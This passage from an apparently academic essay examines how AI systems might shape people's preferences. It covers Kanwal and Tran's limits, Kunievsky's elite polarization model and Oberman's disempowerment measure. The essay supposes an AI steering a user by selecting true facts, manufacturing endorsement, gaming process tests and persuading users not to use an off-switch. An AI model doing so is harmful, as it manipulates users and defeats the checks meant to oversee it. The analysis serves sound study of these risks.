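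These examples show that some shaping of people's wants is legitimate, but they don't justify much of it. An addict who seeks treatment usually wants to stop wanting the drug, and citizens can vote out a government whose schools teach things they object to. The servant has not asked for help and has no vote in the company that runs the system.

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on influence. A system should not create conflict among people's momentary wants, goals, sense of identity and deeper values. The people it changes should not look back with regret. It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, or increase their factual errors. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

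Most of these limits treat the servant's two stories alike. To apply the limit on distance, developers compare her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline. In both stories, the system changes her values by 2 on X and 3 on Y, for a total of 5 if developers add the changes together. A maximum of 4 would prevent both her release and her manipulation, and a maximum of 6 would allow both. In both stories, she has no regrets because she judges by her new values, and the system need not tell her anything false. It could even make her more coherent by talking her out of any remaining resentment that conflicted with her wish to serve.

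The limit that keeps her options open can distinguish the stories, because bookkeeping, unlike watching videos, would give her another way to earn a living. But it does so by considering what she will be able to do, much as Nussbaum would. Kanwal and Tran also apply it most strongly when the system is uncertain about a person's preferences, so it would apply less strongly to a system that has reduced its uncertainty by making those preferences simple and steady.

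They do see the difficulty that matters most to a radical. They write that comparing a person with what she would have been without the system protects against manipulation, but is insufficient where existing preferences "encode structural harm", as with discrimination or addiction. In such cases, preserving her agency may require intervention. They rightly say that somebody must then decide which changes count as improvements, but their formal model provides no way to make that decision.

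### Elites that choose what the public wants

When someone influences one servant, the rest of society can still object, but a company or party that can influence millions of people may also influence the majority that is supposed to control it. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what opinions an elite would want the public to hold if AI made persuasion cheap.

In the model, an elite prefers one of two policies in each period, but its preference may reverse as circumstances change. It needs the support of half the public to enact the policy it prefers. Persuasion costs money, and the cost rises faster than the share of people whose minds the elite changes. Suppose 80% of the public support the policy the elite wants today. If the elite wants the opposite policy tomorrow, it will have to win over another 30%. If the public is evenly divided, the elite can get either policy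 by persuading very few people. Kunievsky proves that any change a single elite makes to public opinion will therefore be towards an even split.

When two rival elites take turns in power, each must also consider that an evenly divided public is cheap for its rival to sway. Each may therefore prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a level of public agreement high enough to make winning people round expensive for the rival. Cheaper persuasion can thus produce either more division or more agreement.

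Polsby thought that agreement between classes showed a harmony of interests, and Lukes replied that power might have produced the agreement. On Kunievsky's model, power might also produce disagreement. A town that argued about its smoke every year and split evenly would look like a healthy democracy to Dahl's colleagues, even though the company might have divided it on purpose.

The model is a warning, not evidence that any elite behaves this way. It assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it until somebody pays to move it again, but in the experiments more than half of the effect had disappeared within a month. It also assumes that rival elites take turns, while in most democracies they campaign at the same time and partly cancel out each other's influence. Kunievsky leaves open whether the elite is selfish or wants what is best for everyone and has to wait for the public to agree.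 The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the servant's problem also arises at the scale of a country.

### Standards based on what people say they want

If the test of people's interests is what they now endorse, a system that can produce endorsement can pass the test by producing it. The servant who now loves the videos endorses watching them. Ratings from Claude's users suggest how this could happen without anyone planning it, since people may approve of exchanges that weaken their judgement, and training then produces more of them. Learning each person's tastes separately does not solve the problem. Gârbacea favours this approach but concedes that it risks psychological manipulation and locking in people's values.

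A partial defence is to ask people again later, in a different setting. If the servant stops using the system for a month and then says she would rather see her sister, her earlier endorsement probably depended on continued persuasion. The experiments suggest that much influence would fade in this way. But a break cannot reveal a change that lasts, and a company can discourage breaks.

A user's initial wants are harder to corrupt, because the system cannot influence a record made before it arrived. But it can still benefit from which record developers choose. If they update her stated preferences every month, the system can cause her wants one month and faithfully serve them the next. If they never update the record, the system is locked in to wants she may no longer have. A child who has talked to chatbots since learning to speak may have no record from before AI could influence their wants.

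An old record is most useful as a reason to ask questions. Suppose it shows that the servant used to spend her Sundays with her sister and now spends them watching videos. She might explain that they quarrelled, or she might be unable to say why she stopped going. Asking about the change does not require claiming that she was wiser before. But if a servant's employers shaped her long before the system existed, her old record will be full of their influence, and the questions will be about whoever helped her to change.

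Relying on informed choice doesn't remove the problem, because a system can steer people by selecting which truths to tell them. A system may know a thousand true things about domestic service and living alone, while the servant can take in perhaps twenty in an evening. One selection would keep her in service and another would make her leave. A system that predicts her responses can find either, and she could check every statement without finding an error. The method of drafting a dozen replies and sending the most persuasive one already uses this kind of selection.

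Personal information added little persuasive effect in the experiments, which suggests that the danger from tailoring facts to individuals was still modest in 2025. Selecting facts that persuade people in general was much more effective. A good check would be to give the servant a second adviser with the opposite aim and vary who speaks first. If she reaches the same decision every time, neither adviser's selection of facts had much influence on it. If her decision depends on the order, neither answer can fairly be called her informed choice. The advisers would have to be independent, however, and two systems that learned from much the same text may leave out the same facts.

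### Standards that look beyond what people say

The servant's capabilities do not depend on whether she is pleased, so a system cannot improve them by pleasing her, but it can make them irrelevant. Suppose she has savings, a trade and an unlocked door, but the system has influenced her so that she never thinks of using them. She is still above Nussbaum's minimum for every capability. Nussbaum would accept her situation, as she accepts the nun's choice, but Lukes would want to know who brought it about.

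A system can also make people seem more capable than they are. With an assistant to manage her budget and draft her letters, the servant may run her own life very well until the company raises its price or shuts the service down. The obvious test is to see what she can do without it, though not every failure would matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost nothing important if they have satellite navigation, and are concerned only about skills that people need to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. An observer might reasonably disregard the servant's forgetting how to add up a column of figures, but not her being unable to tell whether a job offer was good.

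Pettit's standard is unchecked power over the servant's choices, so here it applies to the company. If the company can alter what its system encourages her to want, and she, the courts and the regulators can do nothing about it, the company dominates her even if the system has only ever encouraged her to take evening classes. An observer can establish this by examining contracts, laws and access to the software, none of which changes when her wants do.

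Oberman (2026) quantifies a similar idea in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defining a person's power as what she can still guarantee herself whatever her adviser says. Suppose the servant still has her initial values but has come to follow the system's advice for four hours out of ten. She can be sure of six hours of X, worth 18, but the system might direct the other four to Y, worth 4. The value she can guarantee herself has fallen from 30 to 22, even if the system has so far recommended only X. Oberman measures this loss by the person's initial values and leaves changes in those values to future work. The definition captures reliance well, but it does not yet cover a servant who makes every decision herself and wants what the system taught her to want.

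The standard can still fail if a company shapes the wants of the people who are supposed to exercise control. It might give the servant a switch that turns off all persuasion, then persuade her never to use it. Or it might submit to a regulator that answers to the voters, but shape what the voters want, as Kunievsky's elite does. Spreading control among bodies that do not all depend on the same system for information would help. A court that can order a company to hand over its records, for example, can act even if neither the servant nor a majority of voters is dissatisfied.

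Process tests were designed for cases where someone has produced another person's contentment, but a system that can predict the result of a test can prepare for it. Geuss asks whether people would keep a belief or a want if they knew how they had acquired it. The system could work out which histories the servant would accept and use only those. If she would mind having been changed by an advertisement but not by a friend, the system could persuade the friend. Or it could first teach her that taking guidance from an AI is sensible, so that she would approve when she heard the whole story. The manipulation clause in the EU's AI Act might not cover this either, if every message is honest and no single decision does her significant harm.

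However, AI's influence on someone can be recorded in far more detail than an upbringing. Nobody has a transcript of the servant's childhood, but a company can keep every message its system sent her, the replies it rejected, and the score it was trained to raise. An investigator who saw that the system had picked each reply for its power to change her mind would know that somebody had steered her, even if each reply looked innocent on its own. An experiment that withheld the influence from some users at random would also give much better evidence than Lukes had about what people would have wanted without it. But somebody would have to require the company to keep the records, run the experiment and let outsiders see both.

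Under Williams's rule, the servant's approval of the system also doesn't count in its favour if the system produced that approval, however warm the company makes it. But the records would look the same if the system had used its most persuasive replies to get her to attend the bookkeeping class. The investigator could prove that the system had changed her, but to say whether it had harmed her, he or she would still have to look at what she can now do and who still has power over her.
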